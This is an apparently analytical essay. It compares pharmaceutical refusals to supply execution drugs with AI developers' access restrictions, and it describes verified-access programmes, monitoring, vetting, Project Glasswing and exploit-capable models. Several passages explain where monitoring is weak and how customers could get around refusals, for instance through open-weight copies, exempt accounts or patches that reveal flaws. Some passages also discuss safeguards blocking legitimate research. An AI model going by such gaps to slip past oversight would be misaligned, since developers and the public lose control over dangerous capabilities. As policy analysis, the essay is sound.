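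After companies refused to sell them drugs for executions, states found other suppliers. Missouri bought from a pharmacy that mixed its own drugs and had more than 1,800 regulatory violations. Arizona bought from a distributor operating from the back of a London driving school. Lain writes that an Ohio prison official told staff phoning a seller to "make sure you say we are the Department of Mental Health". Several states passed laws that kept their suppliers secret, so the public knew less about executions than before the refusals.

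Other states changed the method of execution. Alabama carried out the first nitrogen gas execution in 2024. Louisiana also adopted nitrogen and in 2025 ended a 15-year pause in executions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2025). The Center also reports that one nitrogen execution in Alabama lasted nearly 40 minutes. South Carolina became the first state in 15 years to use a firing squad, The Intercept (2025) reports. In June 2026 a federal judge barred Alabama from executing a prisoner with nitrogen and called the method unconstitutionally cruel, according to CBS News' *Alabama's nitrogen gas executions constitute cruel and unusual punishment, judge rules*.

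The shortage slowed executions. The law professor Eric Berger found that they had stopped in many states, often because of problems with lethal injection. Lain argues that lethal injection has "brought the death penalty to its knees", partly by drawing public attention to botched executions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rise in executions from 25 in 2024 to 48 in 2025, reported in the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Numbers Are In* (2025). Florida, which uses lethal injection, accounted for most of the increase.

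As of October 2026, 28 states and the federal government still authorised lethal injection, which remained by far the most common execution method since 1976, according to New Vision's *Lethal injection, nitrogen, firing squads* (2026). *Are Firing Squad Executions Seeing a Revival in the U.S.?* (Greene, 2026) reports that continuing supply problems and a series of botched injections were leading officials to consider other methods.

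The drug makers' refusals probably delayed many executions and kept their products out of most of them, but they did not stop a determined government, and some prisoners may have died more painfully as a result. Governments also helped the drug makers by closing off the prisons' other suppliers, and no government is doing that to the Pentagon. However, prisons could get around a refusal more easily than an agency that relies on a hosted model. An execution takes a few doses, which a prison can get by lying in one phone call, while an agency that reads messages all day needs continuous access to the model. The agency can avoid that dependence by running its own copy of a good open-weight model.

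### Verified access for cybersecurity and biology

A company can apply both kinds of rule at once. With the model's original values, adding the use rule to the customer rule in the closed system raises the net benefit from 36 points to about 42. In the open system, using both rules gives a net benefit of 64 points, slightly less than the use rule alone, because the company loses 18 points of harmless work to stop harm that its monitoring would mostly have caught.

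Verified access is meant to do better by using a customer's identity to interpret their conduct. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from its owner or from an attacker. In the model, d is therefore low however much the developer can see. Knowing that the request comes from the bank that wrote the code makes the innocent explanation much more likely.

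OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the expansion of an access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The best-vetted customers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less and can examine compiled software without its source code. OpenAI warned that it might limit access where it could see little of how the model was used, for example when it stored none of a customer's data or the customer came through another company's platform. The programme therefore still relies on monitoring after OpenAI has verified a customer's identity.

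Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Individual researchers can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, while organisations can also apply for Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their work and attest to their security controls. Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, so a consultancy that wants to test its clients' software has to apply again. Approved users must still follow the full usage policy, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access.

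The programme also has something close to a customer rule. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it thinks they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities. It also considers whether a government could compel access. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, so the government has a say in who gets the strongest tools.

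Monitoring is weaker for some customers. The programme normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain data, but organisations that already had an exemption for its top models can keep it for now. Only exempt organisations can join through Amazon's Bedrock service, which does not yet support human review of automated flags. For exempt organisations, the programme relies mainly on the original vetting, much as a rule about which customers to accept would. Anthropic plans to replace the exemption with monitoring that runs on data in the customer's own cloud.

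Verified access exists partly because use rules block so much legitimate work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Better safeguards can quickly reduce the disruption. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that newer biology safeguards interrupted harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85 per cent less often than those used at Fable 5's launch, but still sent professional research questions to other models. Vetted life scientists can instead apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was open only to American organisations, so a vaccine laboratory in Senegal had to wait however good its controls were.

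### Project Glasswing

When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, access depended almost entirely on who the customer was. Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release publicly, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, according to Fortune (2026), along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

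Epoch AI, an outside reviewer, concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. This supports some restriction, since an exploit is more useful to an attacker than to someone who only wants to repair the flaw.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. Because Anthropic was choosing customers by what they protected, it could accept a military alliance but not a harmless small firm.

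Anthropic meant the restriction to give defenders a head start, and never expected it to keep such capabilities scarce for long. In June it thought that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Gaining time is a better argument for refusing customers than the usual one, because it still holds when the customers can soon go elsewhere. How much a few months' delay helps depends mostly on whether defenders use it to repair software.

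The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to advanced tools, but it had admitted only about 200. Many smaller defenders therefore had to depend on large suppliers to repair the software they shared.

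Within months Anthropic had moved towards restricting uses. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public but blocked most help with hacking. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, released in September, to look for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still blocks help with exploits. As the safeguards became more precise, Anthropic needed to refuse fewer people.

In August Anthropic added a third approach, limiting what the customer receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a product can run the model in the background and return only a patch or an alert. A hospital can then repair its software but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic needs to know less about the hospital because the hospital could do less with this access. The patch still points to the flaw, so a dishonest customer could learn something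 about how to attack unpatched systems.

### A named customer for a named use

OpenAI's biology programme goes furthest in combining refusal of customers with restrictions on use. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may use the programme only for activities in its approved application. It must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name someone to oversee access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

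Approving customers only for the uses described in their applications makes breaches easier to recognise. A reviewer who reads an isolated question about a virus may need an expert to judge whether it is dangerous. If the customer's approved application covers only cancer drugs, the reviewer can begin by asking why the customer wants to know about viruses. Enforcement also doesn't have to start with an accusation, because the customer can correct an honest mistake by amending its application.

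Vetting can't stop an approved scientist from misusing a model if they ask only plausible questions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, which covers a similar programme for cybersecurity, says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Vetting also favours institutions with compliance staff, so a talented researcher at a small university may give up on the application.

OpenAI requires prior approval for national security work, and each approval names a partner and a use. This should work well for an army that wants to translate manuals on OpenAI's ordinary service, where OpenAI could easily notice if the army translated intercepted calls instead. On a classified network, OpenAI would often have to take the army's word for what it was translating. OpenAI would need to trust the army less if it supplied a tool that could only read maintenance manuals, rather than a general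 model, under the same approval.
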